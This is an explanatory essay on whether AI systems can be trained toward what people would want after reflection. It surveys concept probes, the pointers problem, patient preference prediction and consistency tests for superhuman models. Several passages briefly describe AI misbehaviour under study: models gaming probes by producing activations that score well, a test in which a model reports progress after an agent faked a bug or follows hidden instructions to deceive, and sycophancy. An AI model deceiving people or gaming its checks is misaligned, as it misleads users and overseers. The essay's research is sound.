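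To go further, a developer has to assume that the model already has a concept of what a person would want under improved conditions. The developer also has to assume that training on flawed labels leads the model to use that concept rather than a concept of what raters approve of, even in cases nobody can label. Burns and colleagues make a similar assumption about concepts such as honesty. They suppose that a very capable model will have a version of the concept that we would endorse if we understood everything the model understands, and that training can bring it out. But they also assume that their plan does not require solving the hard questions about human values, so they do not rely on the method working for idealized preferences.

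Success on other tasks only weakly supports the assumption, because the same method's results varied so much between tasks. A developer who had seen only the language benchmarks would have expected a PGR well above 0.1 for reward modelling.

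## Pointing training at a model's internal concept of what people would want

Several researchers have proposed finding a model's internal concept of what people would want and using it directly as the training target. A developer who could find the right concept would not have to rely on flawed labels to elicit it.

### Three ways to use a learned concept

Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, proposed the version that requires the least work from the developer in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Networks trained only to predict often develop simple representations of things such as trees, sometimes in a single neuron. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that they also develop a simple representation of human values. Further training on people's judgments might then lead the network to use that representation, because it makes the judgments easy to predict.

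For this to work, the labels must be good enough to point to human values but too poor for the system to learn how people produce them. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, a system that tracks considered preferences needs about 0.47 extra bits per label to account for raters' predictable mistakes. Suppose it takes 200 bits more to refer to "what raters approve" than to "what people would want". Predicting the raters then takes fewer bits in total after about 430 labels. But the developer also needs enough labels to distinguish the target from, say, a million unrelated concepts that match the labels half the time. That requires about 20 bits, and each label provides 0.53, so about 40 labels are needed. Training would therefore favour the target only between 40 and 430 labels. If referring to raters' approval took just 10 bits more, there would be no such range.

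Wentworth accepts that the range may not exist. Even if the simple representation exists, he gives a 10–20% chance that training latches onto it. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working. The failure he most expects is that developers, through trial and error, will select a system for looking as though it works.

In a later post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes pointing the system at the concept by hand. With good enough tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, a developer would find the concept and the process by which the system searches for ways to reach a goal, then rewire that process to make the concept its goal. He calls this retargeting the search. He admits that somebody still has to pick the right concept, and guesses that "user intention" is easier to express in a system's internal terms than "human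 values".

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has a similar plan for future systems that learn the way brains do. He thinks such a system would have one part that produces thoughts and another that assigns each thought a value. A developer could find the activity in the system that corresponds to "human flourishing" and set its value very high. The system might then value anything involving flourishing, just as a teenager whose hero declares that the moon is wonderful may start to value anything involving the moon, from trading cards to astronaut training. Byrnes considered using Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition instead, but decided it was too abstract. He could recognize flourishing in a scene from ordinary life but had no idea what extrapolated volition would look like.

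### Whether models have the concept

Some researchers think that training on human text has already given models a grasp of human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who recently left AI safety work, says in Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that a model trained this way "understands human values fairly innately now". This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and it is about values in general, not specifically what people would want after reflection.

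Wentworth has since said that his 70% was about the things people care about, such as trees or other people, and that he is less sure whether "human values" is itself a natural concept. What someone would want after reflection is even further removed from anything that appears directly in a network's training data. *The pointer resolution problem*, a critique of retargeting, adds that the concepts may exist but be very fuzzy. A model with a fuzzy concept might recognize that the woman would not want an assistant to invent vacancies, but be unable to weigh her career against living with her partner.

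A model can also have the concept without the facts needed to apply it. Peng and colleagues' simulations predicted individual answers poorly even with extensive data about each person, and a model would need at least as much information about the woman to correctly infer what she would want after reflection.

### Looking for truth without labels

Nobody can label fully informed verdicts, so a method that finds concepts without labels would be very useful. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's representation of truth this way in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

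Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and attaches "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. The probe gives each version a probability of being true. Training penalizes it if the two probabilities do not add up to 1, and if it is unsure:

Loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both results in a loss of 0.25, and giving 1 and 0 results in a loss of zero. The loss is calculated without using the right answer, but Burns and colleagues expected truth to be one of few things in a model that would make it low.

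These are the average results for five models on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Taking the model's own answers, adjusted for bias toward one option | 67.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

The method also worked despite misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the method doesn't identify which end of the direction it finds means "true". In these tests, the researchers used whichever reading scored better, which requires knowing the correct answers, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

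Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, there is a probe that tracks that property and has a loss of zero. For example, the probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe. That depends on which features are easiest to find in the activations, so they tested whether it does.

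Researchers gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added to each at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two simpler unsupervised methods had learned to detect the added word, and so had many of the contrast-consistent probes. When the prompt instead included a character called Alice's opinion of each review, the probes detected her opinion. In another test, Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes matched her wrong answers, though they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

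Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the review test may have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than anything about Alice. Either way, they were not detecting the review's sentiment. Probes trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain the information. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness. The search removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their wording, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

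The loss fits considered preferences even less well than it fits truth. Suppose the two statements are "On reflection she would rather move" and "On reflection she would rather stay". If the options are on a par, as Chang argues they can be, both statements are false. A probe that correctly gave 0 to both would have a loss of 1, four times the loss of a probe that gave 0.5 to both. The search would therefore favor a concept on which she always prefers one of the options.

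### Near neighbours

A more elaborate consistency test would probably exclude arbitrary features such as "banana" versus "shed". Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude other people's beliefs, because these are about as consistent as knowledge. They also expect models to represent many such beliefs, because features for what each political group, culture or famous person thinks help predict internet text.

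A concept of considered preferences has similar neighbours, including what people say they want, what a rater would approve and what a typical author thinks people should want. In these invented cases, the woman starts out wanting to move:

| Case | What she says she wants | What a rater would approve | What a typical author would advise | Her verdict after a week of inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
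| Plenty of jobs in the new city | Move | Move | Move | Move |
| A few phone calls would show there are no jobs | Move | Move | Stay | Stay |
| Few jobs, but she finds she is tired of her field | Move | Move | Stay | Move |

A probe trained only on cases like the first could have learned any of the four concepts. The second case rules out the concepts of what she says and what a rater would approve, and the third rules out conventional advice. The author's view may be the hardest to exclude in practice, because much of the text about what people would want on reflection is the author's opinion of it.

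Training an assistant may add another neighbouring concept, namely what the assistant is going to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that token now or later. It therefore shows which words a model is disposed to produce, including words that never appear in its output.

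In one example, a user says their pain has gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While a trained assistant was still processing the user's sentence, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the same model before assistant training, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels". A developer searching the trained model for "what is good for this user" might therefore find "what the assistant would advise" instead. These are the same for an overdose but may differ for a decision such as whether to move house. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, which excludes "what she would want after a year of thought", although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases.

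### From a concept to behaviour

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a concept as a training target. The team trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled claims as supported or unsupported, and the team trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict those labels. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes, trained on Gemini's grades of earlier attempts, scored the result, and that score was the main part of the reward.

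The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
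| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Most of this reduction comes from the monitoring and inserted corrections, not from a change in how the model answers unaided. With both in place but no new training, the original model already made roughly 31% fewer false claims. The 10 points are still informative because they did not come from the model saying less. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

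As a baseline, the team asked Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 corrections gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using those grades. This suggests the activations contain information missing from the model's stated judgments, though the probes had the advantage of being trained on Gemini's labels.

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The saving would matter far more if each label took a person a week. Prasad and colleagues expect probes to need fewer examples than a full reward model, because the relevant features are already in the network. Three hundred considered verdicts might then be enough to train a probe, although the team drew its own examples from a dataset of about 20,000 questions. Gemini could also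 search the web to check whether a claim was true, but it couldn't look up the woman's considered preference that way.

Some methods train a model on its own internal signals, without outside labels or rewards. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one called Reinforcement Learning from Internal Feedback. Farquhar's objection applies here too, since the developer still has to show what the signals represent.

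Gurnee and colleagues used internal concepts to change behaviour in a different way. The directions they find with their lens seem to carry much of a model's silent reasoning. Anthropic, whose Claude models they studied, says that when researchers blocked these representations, Claude still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities. If a model reasons with things it might say, training it to say something different when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks it to reflect.

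To test this, the team interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote an answer using 20 principles sampled from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The team then trained the model to give such answers without seeing the principles, but did not train it on the tasks themselves.

They scored the model from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest) on two tests, without asking it to reflect. In one, the model had to give a progress report after an agent had faked a software bug. In the other, it had a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive. They then repeated the tests after removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" from the model's activations.

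| Test | Original model | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Faked bug, ethics words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deceptive role, ethics words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the faked bug, removing the words shrank the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so those concepts account for most of the improvement. On the deceptive role, removing the words made both models more deceptive, but the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement from training remained.

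This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model's concept of reflection to guide its behaviour. But the model wrote the reflections itself, based on a company's principles, and the tests measured honesty. A developer could instead train on records of what people concluded after thinking a decision over. An assistant trained this way might learn to serve people's considered preferences, or it might only learn to sound reflective.

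Retargeting the search also requires a general search process to retarget, and one commenter under Wentworth's post doubts that the systems that matter will contain one. Another notes that the chess program Stockfish depends on rules of thumb for winning in its search. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replies that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide whatever the destination. The chess objection seems stronger for advice, because learning which phrases please people teaches an assistant little about what they would want after a year.

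### Optimization and new situations

Training a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to produce activations that score well without the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. After 360 training steps, the probes chose corrections about as well using the trained model's activations as using the frozen copy's. The test covered one behaviour and a fairly short training run. Gemini both supplied the labels and judged the results, though the team also checked examples by hand.

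Even for truth, evidence is mixed on whether probes work in new situations. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task often worked on unrelated ones. But Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on trick questions depended on whether the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally. That instruction should make no difference to a probe that detects what a model knows.

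Byrnes raises a problem that better probes would not solve. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a set of associations that usually occur together, but they may stop doing so as the system learns more or the world changes. Suppose a woman could choose to dissolve her attachment to a place as easily as she takes a painkiller. "What she would want on reflection" might then mean either what she would want with the attachment or what she would want without it. The original training would not determine which of these the system pursued, and Byrnes says that his plan offers no control over how such cases turn out.

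### The labels that separate one concept from another

To choose between two candidate concepts, a developer needs cases in which they give different results, and needs to know which result is right. But a developer who already knew what people would want on reflection would not need to look for the concept. This circularity affects all three proposals, because a better tool for finding concepts produces more candidates without showing which one to use.

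Recording people's verdicts after they reflect can remove part of the circularity. Suppose 300 people judge advice on the evening they receive it and again after a week of inquiry, and 60 of them change their minds. A probe that had learned to predict the first verdict would match only 240 of the later ones, so the developer could reject it. A probe that had learned to recognize conventional advice would be harder to reject. If it matched 285 of the later verdicts and the best candidate matched 290, the difference could easily be due to chance.

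The developer could learn more from the same number of deliberations by choosing questions on which the probes disagree. If two probes disagree on 5% of questions, people would have to deliberate on about 2,000 randomly chosen questions to cover 100 that distinguish the probes. Running both probes on 10,000 unlabelled questions would take little compute and find about 500 disagreements. The developer could then pay people to deliberate on 100 of those.

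Even carefully chosen labels record what people concluded after a particular procedure, so the concept "what people conclude after a week of inquiry" will fit them at least as well as "what people would want with full information". Using several procedures helps somewhat. A probe that had learned what people say after a week with a careers adviser should fail on people who spent the week talking to couples who had moved. But a probe that had learned "what people conclude after about a week" would succeed on both groups, and where the groups reach different conclusions, the developer has to decide whose to use.

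Before relying on a candidate concept, a developer can also test how it responds to changes in the prompt, as Byrnes suggests. If the developer halves the number of vacancies in the new city, the reading for the woman should move toward staying. If the developer changes only the mood of the person rating the advice, the reading should stay the same. The developer can run these checks without her verdict, but has to decide which changes should matter. That is easy for vacancies and moods, but it is much less clear whether the reading should change if she has simply grown used to the idea of leaving.

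## Testing a system against a target nobody can label

Doctors sometimes have to act on a preference that nobody can observe. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and dependent on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

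Medical researchers have spent decades trying to predict preferences that nobody can observe, and political scientists have tried to estimate how people would vote if they knew more. Both groups have had to work out what counts as a good prediction when nobody can check it against the right answer.

### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

Under the substituted judgment standard, a relative or other surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. This is an easier target than an idealized preference, because the surrogate has to judge what the patient would have said with her ordinary knowledge, not with full information.

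Researchers measure surrogates' accuracy by putting hypothetical cases to people who can still decide for themselves. In one case, the patient imagines that a stroke has left her in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. She says whether she would want doctors to revive her if her heart stopped, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

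The 68% is hard to judge without knowing how much patients agree with one another. In one national survey, 75% of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who guessed that answer for everyone surveyed would be right 75% of the time.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who wrote the review, also tested a rule of this sort in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The rule predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates beat their usual 68%.

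By always giving the most common answer, a predictor can be as accurate as a patient's husband about what she would want, without using any information about her. The developer of an AI system that predicts what people would want on reflection should therefore report how often the most common answer would have been right.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes, experiences and treatment preferences, then use the patterns to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Critics objected that respecting a patient requires acting on her own reasons, not on what people like her usually want. Others pointed out that patients also have preferences about how the decision is made, such as how much say their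 family has.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalized predictor, a language model given extra training on material from the patient's life. This could include her emails, her past treatment decisions, or her choices in exercises that made her trade one value against another. The system would also predict how she wanted her family involved and how certain she was of her preferences.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used other machine-learning methods and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used more information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. This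 is good evidence that a statistical model can compete with relatives on a common medical question, but the study still measured accuracy against people's survey answers.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a personalized language model would add much. If S had written about artificial feeding in an email, her doctors could read the email itself and see more of its context than a model would preserve. If she had written nothing relevant, the model would produce a plausible answer based at best on what other people want. This argument is less convincing when the evidence is hundreds of small clues scattered across ten years of emails, because no doctor could read and weigh them all.

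But a language model may also fail to use the evidence it has about a person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's moral choices and asked them to predict the person's other choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision, so the examples contained useful information for predicting the other choices. A developer can run the same check on an assistant by removing the personal data and seeing whether its predictions get worse.

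Predictions for real patients will remain hard to check even as models improve. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) points out that there may be no record of what a patient wanted, and nobody can ask her now. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

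They recommend comparing predictors on hypothetical cases, as the surrogate studies did. Where possible, researchers could also study people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. They would give a system only older data about these people, then compare its predictions with what the people say shortly before they lose that capacity and, if they recover it, afterwards.

Even a recorded answer may be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. Suppose 30% of people reverse their answer to a yes-or-no question between the test and the illness. A predictor that matched every answer at the time of the test would then be right for only 70% of people once they were ill.

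### Estimating what better-informed people would choose

Larry Bartels's "Uninformed Votes" (1996) estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had been fully informed. As he explains in *The Irrational Electorate*, in The Wilson Quarterly, he compared the votes of well-informed and less-informed people with similar characteristics, then used the differences to estimate how each voter would have chosen with more knowledge. Actual votes fell about halfway between these estimates and coin tosses.

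An invented example shows the steps. A researcher asks 1,000 residents about a proposed road toll and gives them a short quiz on transport policy:

| Group | Low score: people | Low score: in favour | High score: people | High score: in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 | 30% | 100 | 60% |
| 40 and over | 200 | 25% | 300 | 45% |

In total, 365 people, or 36.5%, favour the toll. To estimate informed opinion, the researcher supposes that everyone under 40 would answer like the well-informed people under 40, and does the same for the older group:

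Informed support = (500 × 0.60 + 500 × 0.45) / 1,000 = 52.5%

A majority would apparently favour the toll if everyone knew the facts. Bartels's model used the same reasoning but adjusted for other characteristics as well as age.

Suppose the researcher did not ask who cycles to work. Cyclists follow transport news, so they do well on the quiz. Regardless of how much people know, 70% of cyclists and 20% of everyone else favour the toll. If cyclists make up 20% of the low scorers and 80% of the high scorers among people under 40, and 10% and 50% in the older group, these figures reproduce the table exactly. But teaching everyone the facts would change nobody's mind, so informed support would still be 36.5%, and the estimate would be 16 percentage points too high.

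Asking about cycling would solve the problem here, but a researcher can adjust only for causes she has thought of and measured. To deal with the others, she could teach the facts to a randomly chosen half of the low scorers and compare their answers with those of the other half.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the statistical approach used by Scott Althaus and others with a deliberative poll of the same people. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion on a range of policies. Their agreement makes it less likely that the effect comes entirely from an unmeasured cause, though a deliberative poll changes more than what people know.

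The size of the effect on an election is less certain. Researchers who extended Bartels's method to include turnout estimated that more knowledge would mainly make people more likely to vote and strengthen their existing leanings. In their estimates, few people changed their vote, and those changes largely cancelled out.

An AI developer could apply the method to ratings of advice. Suppose raters who know the job market in the new city give lower scores to a reply encouraging the woman to move. The developer could estimate how all raters would score the reply if they had the same knowledge. But people who know that job market may have gone there for work, and may care more about careers than other raters do. The estimate is also limited to what the best-informed raters know, and none of them knows how either choice would turn out.

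### Stability and logical consistency

Without an answer key, a tester can still look for signs that a system must be wrong. The simplest test is to ask the same question on different days or in different words. Earp and colleagues accept their critics' point that politeness and word choice can alter what a language model predicts about a patient. If a system tells the woman to move when she writes formally and to stay when she writes casually, at least one answer is wrong, unless neither option is better. In that case, the system should have told her so.

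A stable answer can still be wrong, just as a highly rated one can. An assistant that told everyone to stay where they are would pass a stability test every time, and so would one that reliably predicted which advice the woman would rate highly that evening.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed a more general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The tester finds questions whose correct answers are unknown but must be related in a known way. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of those forecasts must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

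Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human. Leela evaluates positions on a scale from -1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. In another position, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but the estimate dropped to zero once Black played the move Leela recommended.

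Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Looking for failures deliberately found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A very strong system can therefore make mistakes that an amateur would recognize, and a tester can find them without being a stronger player.

Language models failed too. GPT-4 predicted worse sports records for later years than for earlier ones, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. Both models are old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies.

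For the woman's decision, a tester might check that adding suitable vacancies in the new city never makes an assistant less favourable to moving. The tester could also check for cycles among moving, staying and a six-month trial. As in the moral graph, random answers to only three comparisons are unlikely to form a cycle, so the tester should add more options. Five options require ten comparisons, and random answers to those would avoid every cycle only about 12% of the time.

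A standard reward model gives each option a single score, so its rankings never contain cycles. Training it on flattering labels changes the scores but can't create a cycle. The model would pass this test even if it ranked every option by how much the woman would enjoy hearing it recommended.

The tests can also fail a good system if the tester chooses the wrong rule. Fluri and colleagues assume that every question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. Suppose a tester assumes that when neither moving nor staying is better, an extra £500 must make moving the better choice. If the two options are on a par in Chang's sense, an assistant that understood this would break the rule, and the tester would record a mistake. Testers of considered preferences should use only rules that hold even when some options have no ranking.

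### Endorsement once reasons are shown

An assistant might tell the woman why it thinks she would choose to stay, then ask whether she agrees. Earp and colleagues report a version of this idea from the medical debate. Ballantyne and Style suggested that a predictor could draft a person's advance directive, which records the treatments they want if they later cannot decide. The person would correct and approve the draft while still able to.

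Approval is more informative here than a star rating, because the person sees the reasoning and can reject it. She might point out that the predictor relied on an email she wrote when she was depressed. But she can object only to what she notices. An assistant could give the woman true reasons for moving, leave out how the move would affect her pension, and still get her full agreement.

A developer could measure how much endorsement depends on persuasion by randomly assigning people to hear a case for one option or the other. Suppose 85% endorse moving after an assistant argues for it, and 70% of a similar group endorse staying after an assistant argues for that. The two figures add up to 155%, so at least 55% of people would have endorsed whichever option the assistant recommended. A developer who tested only the argument for moving would have seen an impressive 85% approval rate and missed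 this effect.

The developer could then show people both cases before asking. This is a harder test, but a system can still pass it and be wrong if neither case mentions an important fact, or if everyone shares a mistaken idea of what living in a new city is like.

### Predicting verdicts the system has not seen

The most direct test is to have people deliberate, keep their verdicts out of the training data, and see whether the system predicts them. Choosing the cases at random, as in Christiano's audits, prevents a system from doing well only on the kinds of cases that can be predicted to be checked by the developer.

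The score needs two comparisons. Suppose 200 people face a choice like the woman's, between staying and moving. On the first evening, 120 want to stay. After a week of inquiry, 140 do, because 30 people have switched from moving to staying and 10 have switched the other way.

| Prediction | Correct out of 200 | Changes of mind predicted, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 140 | 30 |
| Everyone keeps their first answer | 160 | 0 |
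| The tested system | 170 | 20 |

The system does better overall than both simple rules. It identified only 20 of the 40 people who changed their minds. The rule that everyone stays identifies more of them, but it is wrong about the 50 people who wanted to move all along. The system has therefore learned something about which people reflection would affect.

Even a system that predicted all 200 verdicts would reproduce any mistake that everyone shared. Its answers could also be stable and consistent, and people would endorse its reasons because they made the same mistake.

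### What developers say they want and what they measure

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude contains a standard very close to an idealized preference. It says that when people rely on Claude, it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection, and it warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, stated a narrower aim. They said that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them, and they discouraged behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

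The companies' published measurements mostly cover faults that people can recognize without knowing what a particular user would want on reflection. For example, OpenAI reported how much less often GPT-5 was sycophantic than GPT-4o in live traffic. This is sensible to measure, because few people would want flattery in place of good advice. But an assistant could become less sycophantic by contradicting users more often, even when they were right. If it told the woman that she was wrong to want to move, it might be giving her bad advice without flattering her.

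Anthropic's study of disempowerment came closer to the constitution's standard because it counted some users' regrets. But it could not show how many other users would have objected to their reliance on Claude after thinking about it, or how many would have been glad.

A company could test that standard more directly on a random sample of users. Suppose the woman has asked an assistant for advice about her relationship every day for three months. With her permission, the company could show her which decisions she had handed over, give her time to talk to her partner and friends, and ask whether she wanted to keep relying on the assistant as she had. To find out whether her answer came from habit, it could randomly assign some similar users to spend a month without the assistant before asking them. If users who had kept using the assistant endorsed their reliance far more often than those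 who had stopped, the company would know that endorsement depended partly on continued use. It would still have to decide which group could judge better.
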